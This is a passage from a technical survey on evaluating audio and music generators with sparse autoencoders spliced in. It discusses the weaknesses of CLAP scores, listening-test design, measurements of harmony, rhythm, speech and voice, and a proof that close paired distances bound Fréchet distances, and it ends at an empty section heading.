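Given the prompt "a calm piano piece" and the same seed, the original model might produce a slow waltz in C major and the spliced model a sparse piece in A minor with long silences. Both fit the prompt, so both might have a CLAP score of 0.44, even though the splice changed the key, meter and melody.

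The CLAP score measures only how closely a clip's embedding aligns with the prompt's embedding. Based on geometry alone, two clips that both score 0.44 could have any cosine similarity to each other from −0.61 to 1.

A splice can also raise the score by making the model less varied. Scale all embeddings to length 1, and let ā be the average embedding of the original model's piano clips. Their average score is p · ā. Now suppose the spliced model returns the same typical clip for every seed, with an embedding that points in the direction of ā. Its score is

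(p · ā) / ‖ā‖

The average of different unit vectors is shorter than 1, so dividing it by its length raises any positive score. If the cosine between two of the original model's clips averages 0.64, ā has length 0.8, and the score rises from 0.44 to 0.55. A real clip with exactly this embedding may not exist, but a spliced model that always returned the original's best-scoring clip would also raise the average score.

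A Fréchet distance computed from the same embeddings would detect the collapse. For this prompt, the distance would be 0.40, and 0.36 of that would come from the lost variation between clips.

### Agreement with listeners

The CLAP score is also a fairly poor guide to whether people think a clip fits its prompt. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared the score with listeners' ratings for 2,405 pairs of clip and caption. The clips were real recordings and the output of four generators, and about four listeners rated each pair from 0 to 10. The rank correlation between scores and ratings was 0.280 for LAION-CLAP and 0.278 for MS-CLAP.

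A splice test compares two versions of one generator, so the correlations within each generator are more relevant. For LAION-CLAP, they were 0.33 for AudioLDM 2, 0.29 for AudioLDM, 0.18 for Tango and 0.14 for Tango 2. These values may be low because most clips fit their prompts fairly well, which leaves only subtle differences between them. Among pairs that listeners rated above 5, the correlation was only 0.16.

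Ratings from four people are noisy, which limits how high any correlation can go. But noise is only part of the explanation, because Takano and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.457 on the same ratings by training LAION-CLAP further on 1,925 rated pairs to produce Human-CLAP. Researchers have since set up the XACLE Challenge to find better predictors of these judgments. *SPO-CLAPScore* (2026), one of the entries, describes the competition.

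*ELSA* (Suzuki, Tokura and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider comparison on four collections of generated audio with human ratings. The paper's own measure uses a language model to split the prompt into separate sounds, such as "dog barking". A second model extracts each sound from the clip, and Human-CLAP compares each extracted sound with its description. The final score combines these comparisons with the ordinary score for the whole clip. The table gives rank correlations with listeners' ratings.

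| Measure | Fit with prompt, AudioCaps | Fit, Clotho | Fit, MusicCaps | Fit, RELATE | Sound quality, three collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 0.221 | 0.247 | 0.341 | 0.183 | 0.026 to 0.193 |
| MS-CLAP | 0.158 | 0.277 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.069 to 0.087 |
| Human-CLAP | 0.267 | 0.329 | 0.091 | 0.315 | 0.136 to 0.211 |
| ELSA | 0.465 | 0.398 | 0.368 | 0.379 | 0.321 to 0.412 |

Human-CLAP beats the other two CLAP models on everyday sounds but does much worse on the music in MusicCaps. Its extra training used captions of everyday sounds, so the improvement apparently doesn't carry over to music.

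The last column matters when a splice damages the sound without changing its content. LAION-CLAP and MS-CLAP scores are only weakly related to rated quality. This is acceptable in a measure of agreement with the prompt, but it means a splice could add hiss to every clip with little effect on the score.

The figures in the RELATE column are also lower than those from Takano and colleagues, who used ratings from the same dataset. For LAION-CLAP, the column lists 0.183, while Takano and colleagues report 0.280. They excluded listeners who gave high ratings to deliberately mismatched pairs, which may explain part of the difference. They also found LAION-CLAP and MS-CLAP almost tied on this dataset, whereas *CAF-Score* (2026) describes MS-CLAP as by far the weakest CLAP model it tested there.

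CLAP scores averaged over many clips can be more reliable than scores for single clips. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) used listeners' choices between pairs of clips to estimate how well each music generator follows its prompts, then compared these estimates with CLAP scores. The CLAP models with music in their training data agreed best with the listeners. This evidence is about ranking whole generators, which may differ from one another much more than a spliced model differs from its original.

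### Word order and unfamiliar sounds

Some prompts use the same words but mean different things. In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) tested four music-text models, including LAION-CLAP, MS-CLAP and MuQ-MuLan, on captions such as "a distorted guitar and a clean piano". They swapped the two instruments' properties and checked whether a real recording scored higher with the correct caption than with the swapped one. Other captions described which instrument carried the melody or which one entered first. The test used 400 recordings, with two wordings for each caption.

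Averaged over the three properties, the models were right 43% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MuQ-MuLan was right 64% of the time about which instrument carried the melody, but only 38% of the time about which one entered first.

The text encoders account for much of the problem. Swapping the properties moved the caption's embedding by a median cosine distance of 0.007 to 0.030, depending on the model. Replacing words with synonyms, which kept the meaning, moved it by 0.062 to 0.122. Cheng and Lerch suggest, but didn't test, that the encoders learn little about word order in training because they can usually distinguish a caption from the others in the batch without it.

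They also changed the audio, using 300 pairs of mixes in which the same two instruments entered in opposite orders. Each model had to match the mixes to the two captions, and accuracy was 50% to 54%. The CLAP score therefore provides almost no information about whether a splice has made the drums enter before the piano when the prompt asks for the reverse. In tests of everyday sounds by Suzuki and colleagues, Kendall's rank correlation between CLAP scores and listeners' ratings of the order of events was also low, at 0.05 to 0.10.

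An audio-language model, which answers text questions about sound, might be a better judge than CLAP. *MQAScore* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that such a model answers yes to questions about a clip's genre, instruments, mood, vocals and intended use. *AQAScore* (2026) applies question answering to sound in general. Separate answers could show which part of the prompt a splice had lost, whereas a single CLAP score only shows that something changed.

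But an audio-language model may answer without using the audio much. In Cheng and Lerch's tests, Qwen2-Audio chose correctly in 68% of cases with the recording and in 64% with the captions alone, since some captions are more plausible than others. On the mixes with the order reversed, it chose correctly in only 54%. A splice test asks the model the same question about both clips, so a preference for plausible captions affects both answers and can make a damaged clip look as good as an intact one. Before relying on such a model, researchers should check that its answers change when they replace the clip with one that clearly lacks the property.

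CLAP's training data also limits which sounds it can score. Hadjeres and colleagues trained one version of their model on public recordings and another on commercial studio libraries, then compared both with LAION-CLAP. For each clip, they checked whether the model ranked its caption among the ten most similar.

| Model | Correct caption in top ten, AudioCaps | Correct caption in top ten, studio sound effects |
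|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 65.0% | 32.8% |
| Woosh, public data | 59.5% | 40.1% |
| Woosh, studio data | 22.7% | 76.6% |

The CLAP models rank in opposite order on the two test sets. Hadjeres and colleagues note that public recordings often mix several sources and contain unintended noise, while studio libraries are cleaner and have captions in a different style. When a sparse autoencoder is spliced into a generator of studio effects, LAION-CLAP might therefore miss a real loss or respond to a change in background noise. Researchers can run the same retrieval test on the original model's clips and prompts before choosing a CLAP model.

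### What the steering results support

Staniszewski and colleagues also found favorable evidence in their ACE-Step steering experiments. They used SAE directions to change mood, tempo and vocal gender, and compared CLAP and MuQ scores with measurements that didn't depend on matching sound to text. They computed the scores against a short phrase such as "a fast track" or "female vocal singing", not the full prompt.

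| Concept | Independent measurement | Correlation with CLAP | Correlation with MuQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Average frequency of the sound, a measure of brightness | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Tempo | Note onsets per second | 0.986 | 0.982 |
| Vocal gender | A classifier's probability of a female voice | 0.965 | 0.830 |

These correlations are much higher than the ones with listeners, largely because each data point is an average over 100 clips at one steering strength, which removes most of the variation between clips. Suppose that, for single clips, the score and the independent measurement each contain unrelated noise with 2.3 times the variance of the steering effect. They would correlate at 0.30 for single clips but at 0.98 for averages of 100. The score could therefore be unreliable for individual clips despite the high correlations in the table.

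Any two quantities that rise steadily with steering strength will correlate strongly, even if they measure different things. For example, the numbers from 1 to 30 correlate with their own squares at 0.97. Brightness is also only a rough proxy for mood, since a darker recording of a cheerful song is still cheerful.

Still, the scores moved in the right direction as properties of the sound changed. That supports using an average over 100 clips to check whether a splice has removed a property such as female vocals, especially if the researcher scores the clips against a short phrase about that property. It provides less support for interpreting a small change in a single clip's score.

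### Comparing the two clips with each other

CLAP's audio encoder can also compare a spliced clip with the original model's clip for the same prompt and seed. The score is the cosine similarity between the two audio embeddings. Like LPAPS, this is a paired measure, and many changes that a prompt score misses would lower it.

*Doppelganger* (Ash, 2026) provides some reference values. Ash collected 10,420 recordings of everyday sounds and made a synthetic version of each with Stable Audio Open, starting from the recording plus noise. He also tested other generators, two of which received only text. For each synthetic clip, he checked whether the most similar recording, usually out of 3,065, was its source.

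| Synthetic clips | Average CLAP cosine with the source | Source ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio Open, noise 0.45 | 0.78 | 70% |
| Stable Audio Open, noise 0.60 | 0.74 | 61% |
| Stable Audio Open, noise 0.75 | 0.69 | 51% |
| AudioLDM, from the recording | 0.40 | 6% |
| Woosh, from text | 0.57 | 2% |
| ElevenLabs, from text | 0.53 | 2% |

Clips made from text had cosines above 0.5 with recordings they were not based on, only because they were the same kind of sound. So a cosine of 0.55 between a spliced clip and the original is no evidence that the splice preserved anything specific to the seed. AudioLDM had a lower average cosine than the text-only generators, but its clips were matched to the right source slightly more often. This comparison is rough because the last two rows used different sets of clips, but it is another reason not to read the cosine as the percentage of the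 original that was preserved.

Accuracy also depends on the type of sound. With the CLAP embeddings, Ash found the right source for 81% of dish sounds but only 19% of rain sounds, for which separate recordings sound alike. On a smaller task with six candidates of the same type, CLAP was right 92% of the time and human listeners 82%, although the listeners heard slightly shorter clips. So CLAP can be quite good at recognizing a particular clip, even though its scores for agreement with text are weak.

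In the search through 3,065 recordings, the audio networks M2D and BEATs found the right source 90% and 83% of the time, compared with 61% for CLAP. CLAP's ability to handle text is little reason to prefer it for measuring sample-level fidelity.

These experiments involved sound effects and no SAEs, but a splice test can use the same search. For each prompt, the test would generate 20 clips with the original model and 20 with the spliced model, using the same 20 seeds. It would then count how often a spliced clip's nearest neighbor is the original clip with the same seed. Random matching would be right 5% of the time, and a splice that preserves what the seed determined should score far higher. All 20 candidates need to come from the same prompt, or recognizing the type of sound would be enough to find the match. Ash converted his clips to mono and equalized their peak levels, so a test that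 did the same would miss changes in volume or the stereo image.

### Differences for each prompt

For agreement with the prompt, the usual report is one average CLAP score per model. This is a poor way to compare a splice with the original, as these invented scores show:

| Prompt | Original model | Splice A | Splice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo piano | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Rain on a roof | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
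| Dog barking | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Techno with a female singer | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Splice A causes a small, consistent loss, lowering the average score by 0.03. The drops for the individual prompts are 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02, and their average has a standard error of only 0.004. Treating the scores as two unrelated sets of four would give a standard error of about 0.09 and make the drop look like noise, because most of the spread in scores comes from differences between prompts, which both models share.

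Splice B leaves the average score unchanged but halves the score for barking dogs. The higher scores for piano and rain don't make up for this, and they may also indicate a problem, because a model can raise its score by returning one typical clip.

Using the same seeds for both models reduces the noise further. Suppose the scores of clips for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.08. With unrelated seeds, the difference between an original and a spliced score has a standard deviation of 0.11. If sharing seeds gives the two scores a correlation of 0.9, this falls to 0.036, and the same precision needs a tenth as many clips. If the splice changes the output as much as a new seed would, sharing seeds won't help, but comparing the models prompt by prompt still will.

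Both clips should also go through CLAP in the same way. *BRACE* (2025) points out that CLAP takes audio of a fixed length, so its software repeats short clips and cuts long ones, and the scores can vary between runs. Scoring the same part of both clips removes this source of variation. For a 30-second piece, scoring several windows at matching times is better, because a single crop could miss the singer's expected entrance.

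Researchers can also judge whether a drop is large by scoring the original model's clips against the wrong prompts. Suppose these clips average 0.40 with their own prompts and 0.10 with shuffled ones, and the spliced model's clips average 0.37 with their own. The spliced model has kept (0.37 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10), or 90%, of the original's gap between matched and shuffled prompts. Staniszewski and colleagues used a similar scale to find the layers that control musical concepts. They gave one layer a prompt with the concept and the other layers a contrasting prompt, then divided the gain in score by the gain from giving every layer the prompt with the concept. The two most influential layers of ACE-Step averaged 0.49 and 0.29.

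## Listening tests and measurements of single musical or speech attributes

A CLAP similarity or a spectral distance can show that a splice changed a clip, but only a listening test can show whether people would notice. Listening tests are slow, and people often can't say what changed, so it also helps to measure particular attributes of the sound, such as the beat or the spoken words.

No study described so far includes a listening test that compares the original audio generator with the same generator with a sparse autoencoder spliced in and nothing else changed. The listening results below come from studies of audio compression and steering.

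### Asking listeners to tell two clips apart

In an ABX test, clip A comes from the original model and clip B from the spliced model, with the same prompt and seed. Clip X is a copy of either A or B, chosen at random, and the listener has to say which. Someone who hears no difference will be right half the time.

If listeners hear a difference in a share h of the trials and guess in the rest, their share of correct answers is h + (1 − h)/2. A score of 60% therefore means that they heard something in only a fifth of the trials. To tell a true rate p from chance, researchers need roughly

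n = [ (0.5 z_α + z_β √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

trials. With z_α = 1.64, the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no audible difference. With z_β = 0.84, it detects a real difference 80% of the time.

| Correct answers | Trials in which listeners hear a difference | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 23 |
| 70% | 40% | 37 |
| 60% | 20% | 153 |
| 55% | 10% | 616 |

A short test can miss a small difference. With 16 trials, listeners need 12 correct answers to beat chance at the 5% level. If their true rate is 60%, they will reach 12 only 17% of the time, so a failure to beat chance is almost no evidence of fidelity. Reporting an upper limit on the true rate is better. If listeners get 78 of 153 trials right, the one-sided 95% limit is about 58%, which rules out 60%.

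The formula assumes independent trials, but answers from the same listener tend to be similar, as do answers about the same clip. Twenty listeners who each judge eight different pairs therefore provide better evidence than one listener who completes 160 trials. Reporting the results for each clip also helps, as it does with paired distances, because a few obvious changes could account for the whole score.

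ABX suits splices that leave the clip nearly the same, such as one just before the decoder. If the splice turned a slow waltz into a different waltz, everyone would answer correctly, and the test would show only that sample-level fidelity had failed. In that case, researchers could play several examples from each model, then a clip generated from a new seed, and ask which model made it. The same table of trial counts applies, but listeners now have to hear a difference between the models that holds across clips.

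### Rating the size of the difference

In a MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor") test, the listener hears a labeled reference and several unlabeled versions of it, and rates each version from 0 to 100. One unlabeled version is an exact copy of the reference, which should score near 100. Another is the anchor, a deliberately damaged version that should score low. In a splice test, the reference would be the original model's clip, and the versions could include clips generated with different SAEs spliced in at the same site.

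MUSHRA can show that one SAE does more audible damage than another, even when listeners can hear the damage from both. ABX can't do this once everyone answers correctly, but it is better for barely audible changes, because MUSHRA ratings for these tend to bunch near the top of the scale. MUSHRA also requires versions of the same clip. If the spliced model produces a different tune, the rating will reflect the listener's taste in tunes as well as the size of the change.

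In *SAGE*, Brigante, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026) used MUSHRA to evaluate their audio compressor of the same name. Participants rated four compressors' reconstructions of ten 10-second excerpts of commercial music. The anchor was the excerpt with frequencies above 3.5 kHz removed. The researchers kept only the 21 of 38 participants who rated the hidden reference correctly. These participants gave the reference an average of 97.9 and the anchor 15.4.

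SAGE scored 81.6 and SAME-L, the larger of Parker and colleagues' two compressors, scored 81.8. Each average has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so if the errors are independent, the true gap could be up to about 4 points in either direction. The scores therefore don't show that the two compressors sound equally good. Listeners rated CoDiCodec (66.4) and Stable Audio Open's compressor (64.6) clearly lower than both.

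### Automatic measures that agreed with the listeners

Brigante and colleagues also computed automatic scores on five other sets of music. The table gives their results on professionally produced mixes, which are probably the closest match to the music in the listening test. Higher is better for CLAP similarity and the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), and lower is better for the other automatic measures. The last row gives, for each measure, the number of sets on which SAGE and SAME-L both scored better than the other two compressors, as they did with listeners.

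| Compressor | Listeners | FAD, MERT | FAD, CLAP | FAD, PANNs | CLAP similarity | SDR | STFT distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 81.6 | 0.205 | 0.026 | 1.44 | 0.971 | 4.8 dB | 0.857 |
| SAME-L | 81.8 | 0.265 | 0.033 | 1.28 | 0.966 | 9.5 dB | 0.816 |
| CoDiCodec | 66.4 | 0.391 | 0.130 | 11.53 | 0.923 | 1.8 dB | 0.848 |
| Stable Audio Open | 64.6 | 0.510 | 0.118 | 2.48 | 0.944 | 5.0 dB | 0.956 |
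| Sets that matched listeners | | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

On the professional mixes, all three Fréchet distances and CLAP similarity separated the compressors into the same two groups as the listeners, but the distortion ratio and the STFT distance never did. The distortion ratio put SAME-L far ahead of SAGE, although listeners rated them almost the same. It also put SAGE slightly behind Stable Audio Open, which listeners rated 17 points lower than SAGE.

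This is fairly weak evidence for the Fréchet distances. A measure that ranked four compressors at random would rank the right two highest one time in six, and even the best measures failed on two of the five sets. The differences between the distances also don't match the differences between the ratings. With PANNs, CoDiCodec's distance is more than four times that of Stable Audio Open, but listeners rated the two about equally.

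Brigante and colleagues report a listening test by Parker and colleagues that is also evidence against using distortion ratios to predict listeners' ratings. Listeners rated Stable Audio Open higher than the small version of SAME (73.3 against 66.1), although SAME had the better scale-invariant ratio (9.6 dB against 6.2 dB). On all five sets, the MERT and PANNs distances ranked the two in the same order as the listeners did.

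These results apply most directly to SAEs that reconstruct a compressor's output, where each decoded clip has an exact reference. They don't show which measure would match listeners' judgments when an SAE's reconstruction is spliced into a generator.

### What listeners could tell apart in steered music

Staniszewski and colleagues ran a study in which 32 listeners rated 1,279 steered ACE-Step samples from seven steering methods. Most methods had two versions, one that steered all the cross-attention layers and one that steered only the two most influential. Listeners used a slider to vary the steering strength while the music played, then scored each sample from 1 to 5 for how seamlessly the piano, female voice or change of tempo entered the music, for sound quality, and for how gradually the music changed as they moved the slider.

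Listeners could hear some large differences. They gave low scores on all three questions to a method that altered the embedding of the whole prompt. They also preferred contrastive activation addition, an activation-steering method, when it acted only on the two influential layers. In direct comparisons of how seamless the edit was, they favored the two-layer version 47% of the time and the all-layer version 15% of the time, and the rest were ties.

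The average seamlessness ratings were too close to rank the best methods. Contrastive activation addition averaged 3.32, another activation method 3.24 and the SAE 3.22. Based on the study's design, the SAE should have about 183 ratings and the other two about 91 each. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the 0.10 gap between contrastive activation addition and the SAE would have a standard error of about 0.13. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because seven listeners completed all 15 trials and so supplied more than half of the ratings.

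The automatic scores had put the SAE first, but also by a small margin. The two kinds of evidence agree on which methods are poor but don't show which is best. Differences in sound quality and smoothness were smaller still.

Ratings also varied with listeners' self-rated musical skill. People who rated themselves 1 or 2 out of 5 gave FreeSliders, which edits the diffusion model's predictions, an average of 3.38 for seamlessness, the highest of any method in its two-layer version. People who rated themselves higher gave it 2.71. Skilled listeners may notice artifacts that casual listeners miss, although only one participant chose the highest skill level. A splice could therefore pass a test with only casual listeners even if musicians would reject it.

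A splice study would need to replace the question "is the change seamless?", because a spliced clip is supposed to sound the same as the original. The slider would still be useful with only two settings, original and spliced, because listeners could switch between versions without restarting the music.

### Harmony, rhythm, melody and structure

Once listeners or a paired distance have shown that something changed, attribute measurements can help to identify it. Staniszewski and colleagues used four of them to compare steered tracks with unsteered ones:

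- Harmony compares chromagrams, which give the energy in each of the 12 pitch classes (C, C sharp and so on) at each moment, whatever the octave. The score is the average cosine similarity between matching moments.
- Rhythm uses a beat tracker on both tracks. If P is the share of the new track's beats that match a beat in the original, and R is the share of the original's beats that have a match, the score is 2PR/(P + R).
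- Melody is the share of pitched moments at which the two tracks have the same estimated pitch, normally to within half a semitone.
- Structure compares every moment of a track with every other moment of the same track, which gives a grid of similarities. The score is the correlation between the two tracks' grids.

An idealized piece with a steady beat illustrates how they would work. Its first half is a C major chord and its second half is an F sharp major chord, with one melody note over each chord.

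| Change | Harmony | Rhythm | Melody | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything moves up a semitone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything moves up an octave | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The two halves swap places | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The music stays the same, but the tracker finds twice as many beats | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are more informative together than individually. For example, a loss of melody with harmony intact suggests a change of octave. But the first and third rows have identical scores, so telling them apart still requires listening. In the last row, the splice had no effect, and the rhythm score fell because the beat tracker made a mistake.

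The scores don't necessarily reflect musical importance either. A C major chord and a C minor chord share two of their three notes, so changing one into the other gives a harmony score of 0.67. Moving everything up a semitone gives a score of 0, although many listeners wouldn't notice the change without hearing the original. Running a key detector on both clips would be a better way to find out whether an SAE lost the difference between major and minor. Melody scores also need care, because the pitch tracker in this study assumes one note at a time and most music has several.

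To check their main result, Staniszewski and colleagues replaced LPAPS with each of these four measurements in turn, and scored the steering methods with both CLAP and MuQ. Steering only the two influential layers still gave the best trade-off in seven of the eight combinations, which suggests the result didn't depend on a peculiarity of LPAPS. The published figures combine preservation with the strength of the new concept, so they don't show how much harmony or rhythm the steered tracks kept.

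Researchers who splice a sparse autoencoder into the generator should report the four scores separately. Each score should appear next to the same score for two outputs that the original model generated from different seeds, because even unrelated pieces usually share some pitches.

### Words, voices and laughter

Speech is easier to check because we know what the speaker should say. The word error rate is

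(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the text

A speech recognizer supplies the transcript. Speaker similarity is the cosine between two embeddings from a network trained to recognize voices.

Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, show why a single measurement isn't enough. They slowed down three text-to-speech systems in two ways, without an SAE. One added a fixed amount of a "speed" direction to the activation at each step. The other, clamping, set the activation's position along that direction to a target value. UTMOS is an automatic rating of naturalness from 1 to 5.

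| System | Words per second | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | UTMOS | Clips that never ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, unsteered | 3.54 | 6.6% | 0.71 | 3.39 | 0% |
| Qwen3-TTS, fixed addition | 0.56 | 86.1% | 0.10 | 1.98 | 92% |
| Qwen3-TTS, clamped | 2.14 | 8.6% | 0.52 | 2.76 | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS, unsteered | 3.48 | 13.5% | 0.84 | 3.12 | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS, clamped | 2.05 | 9.1% | 0.79 | 2.93 | 0% |
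| CosyVoice2, unsteered | 3.44 | 7.3% | 0.81 | 3.52 | 0% |
| CosyVoice2, fixed addition | 2.13 | 55.3% | 0.73 | 2.98 | 0% |

With fixed addition, CosyVoice2 kept most of the speaker's voice but got more than half the words wrong. With clamping, Qwen3-TTS kept the words but lost much of the voice. A splice could cause either failure, and a test that measures only word accuracy or only voice similarity could miss it.

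The word error rate for MOSS-TTS fell when clamping slowed its speech, perhaps because slow speech is easier to recognize. This would improve quality but not fidelity. The unsteered systems also had error rates of 7% to 14%, partly because speech recognizers make mistakes. In a splice test, it therefore makes sense to compare the spliced clip's transcript with the original clip's transcript as well as with the input text.

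Averages over a whole clip can hide a gradual failure. Verdini and colleagues tracked the speed of Qwen3-TTS word by word on one very long sentence. Adding a fixed amount to speed up the speech made it keep accelerating, while clamping produced a steady rate within a few words. SAE errors also recur at every token, so a speech model with an SAE spliced in could drift in the same way. Plotting each attribute against time would show this drift.

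While steering CosyVoice3 through an SAE reconstruction, Koriagin and colleagues measured laughter and gender with classifiers, and speech rate by the length of the voiced sound. They averaged each measurement over 40 voices reading 10 texts.

| Measurement | Feature turned down | Baseline | Feature turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of laughter | not given | 0.015 | 0.791 |
| Probability that the voice is male | 0.944 | 0.629 | 0.063 |
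| Voiced duration | 10.57 s | 3.96 s | 2.75 s |

These effects are very large, so the measurements can clearly detect strong steering, but it is less certain that they would detect the milder damage from a splice. The researchers used automatic measurements such as laughter probability to screen candidate features, which favors features that trigger the classifier, whether or not people would hear laughter. They also give no word error rate to support their claim that the words were preserved when the speed changed.

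As with prompts, comparing the two models voice by voice is better, because the average could stay at 0.629 even if the splice made some men sound like women and as many women sound like men.

A classifier can detect an attribute in the SAE's sparse code, but the rest of the model may not be able to use the attribute in that form. Measuring the attribute in the finished sound avoids this problem. Koriagin and colleagues tested the code for laughter, and at layer 20 a classifier separated laughter from neutral speech equally well with the sparse code and the original activations. But in the speaking-rate study, classifiers could detect the rate at almost every depth of the three systems, while steering changed it only in a band of middle layers.

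### Automatic quality ratings

Audiobox Aesthetics, from Meta, gives a clip four scores from 1 to 10: content enjoyment, content usefulness, production complexity and production quality. It needs no reference clip, so it is easy to run on a spliced model's output but unsuitable for measuring fidelity.

The steering results show that such a rater's scores may barely change when the music changes a great deal but still sounds well produced. At the maximum strength that Staniszewski and colleagues allowed, which changed a track about as much as a new prompt did, SAE steering raised the average production quality score by only 0.03, from a baseline of 7.40. None of the activation-steering methods changed it by more than 0.16.

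That makes the rater useful only for finding noise, distortion and other damage that makes audio sound bad. Even then, content can affect the scores. Staniszewski and colleagues left mood out of this test because making a track more cheerful directly biased the quality score. Their main quality figure averages all four Audiobox scores, and a splice that simplified the music while adding hiss could lower two of them for unrelated reasons. Reporting the scores separately would make the cause easier to find.

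### Small changes and attributes nobody listed

An imperfect classifier makes a real change look smaller. If it identifies both male and female voices correctly 90% of the time, a drop in female voices from 50% to 45% of clips will look like a drop from 50% to 46%. With unrelated seeds, detecting the drop 80% of the time takes about 1,600 clips from each model with a perfect classifier and about 2,400 with this one. Music adds another source of error, because researchers often have to isolate the singer's voice before classifying it, as Staniszewski and colleagues did.

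Measuring more attributes produces more false alarms. With 20 independent measurements and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a perfect splice would fail at least one 64% of the time. To reduce false alarms, researchers can choose a few attributes in advance, or use a stricter threshold and use new clips to retest any difference they find.

No list of attributes will cover everything. When Brigante and colleagues trained a version of their compressor without a loss term for stereo, the difference between the left and right channels came out about 12 dB too quiet, which narrowed the stereo image. The sum of the two channels was as accurate as before, so any measurement that first converts the clip to mono, including one based on their CLAP model, would have missed the change. A listener with headphones might well have heard it, and the level of the difference signal is easy to measure once someone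 suspects a problem with the stereo image.

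## When scores for single outputs and scores for sets of outputs disagree

A spliced generator can fail every same-seed comparison and still pass every comparison of whole sets. But if both scores use the same embedding, outputs that match pair by pair must also match as sets, so a good paired score implies a good set score.

### Close pairs guarantee close sets

Let X be the embedding of an original clip and Y the embedding of the spliced clip with the same prompt and seed. The paired score is the mean squared distance

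P = E‖X − Y‖²

The Wasserstein distance ignores the seeds. It matches each original clip with one spliced clip in whatever way makes the mean squared distance smallest, and that minimum is the squared distance, W². The one-way relation is

P ≥ W² ≥ FAD

The first inequality holds because the best way to match the clips can't do worse than matching them by seed, which is one of the possible ways.

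For the second, start with a one-number embedding and expand the square. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces this expansion to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet:

E(X − Y)² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂

Here r is the correlation between matched embeddings. Only r depends on how we match the clips, and it can't exceed 1. Setting r to 1 gives (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², which is the FAD, so no matching can give a lower value.

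For longer embeddings, a matrix C of covariances between X and Y takes the place of the correlation:

E‖X − Y‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2C )

We need an upper limit on tr C. Write X₀ and Y₀ for the embeddings with their means subtracted, and take any symmetric matrix A with positive eigenvalues. A squared length can't be negative, so

0 ≤ E‖A^½ X₀ − A^(−½) Y₀‖² = tr(AΣ₁) + tr(A⁻¹Σ₂) − 2 tr C

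Let M = (Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ and choose A = Σ₁^(−½) M Σ₁^(−½). The first two terms on the right both become tr M, so tr C is at most tr M. Since tr M equals the trace of (Σ₁Σ₂)^½ in the FAD formula, this completes the proof when both covariance matrices are invertible. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers the remaining cases. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) calls the right-hand side of the second inequality the squared Gelbrich distance, which equals W² when both sets are Gaussian.

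If P is 0.05, the FAD between the same two sets is at most 0.05. This bound holds for the generated clips themselves, however few there are, so a spliced model that reuses the original's seeds can score below the split-half floor.

The guarantee also holds within each prompt, because matching by seed never mixes prompts. If every prompt has the same number of clips,

P ≥ average FAD for each prompt ≥ FAD of the pooled sets

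The last step follows because matching clips within each prompt is also one way of matching the pooled sets. For FAD, the same argument applies to Gaussians with the sets' means and covariances. Close pairs also limit the Kernel Audio Distance, whose true value is at most 1000P/σ².

Scores that compare each spliced clip with its original also limit how much the average CLAP score can change, but the limit is too loose to be very useful. If X and Y are the CLAP embeddings of the original and spliced clips, scaled to length 1, and P is the mean squared distance between them, the average score can change by at most √P. An average cosine of 0.98 between X and Y gives P = 0.04, which allows a change of 0.2, and many prompts only score about 0.3 with the original clips.

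All of this requires the mean of the *squared* distances. If the earlier splice that turned 1% of clips into hiss 10 units away leaves the rest unchanged, the median distance is 0 and the mean distance is about 0.1. Both look excellent, but the mean squared distance is about 1. A paper that reports only the median therefore gives no guarantee about the sets.

### A different embedding voids the guarantee

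Suppose a splice adds a faint hiss to every clip. One network's embedding depends only on the notes, so P and FAD are both 0. Another network also responds to background noise, and the hiss moves every clip's embedding by 0.5 in the same direction, so P and FAD are both 0.25. The inequality holds in each embedding, but the paired distance from the first network places no limit on the FAD from the second. Likewise, if a study reports LPAPS for pairs and a VGGish distance for sets, the first score places no limit on the second because they use different networks.

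Measures of audio similarity used in practice can be nearly unrelated. *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* rebuilds recordings from their embeddings and scores the results by STFT distance and by similarity in Stable Audio Open's latent space. The absolute correlation between the two scores was between 0.02 and 0.17, so a clip's score on one barely predicted its score on the other. Clips rebuilt from VGGish or CLAP embeddings could miss the exact pitch or timing while keeping a similar timbre and mix of instruments. This suggests that two clips can be close in those embeddings and still contain different notes.

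Two outputs are certain to agree in every embedding only if their waveforms are identical, since every network computes its embedding from the waveform. If distances in a second embedding are at most L times those in the first, P in the second is at most L² times P in the first. But L is normally unknown, and for a neural network it may be very large.

Scores can also seem to break the inequality when they describe different clips. Parker and colleagues compared several versions of their compressor, and the one that reconstructed recordings best ranked behind three others for the quality of generated music. The reconstruction score compares recordings with their decoded versions, while the generation scores apply to new clips from a generator trained on the compressor's latents. The proof doesn't apply to this comparison because it links two scores for the same clips.

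### Matching sets, different pairs

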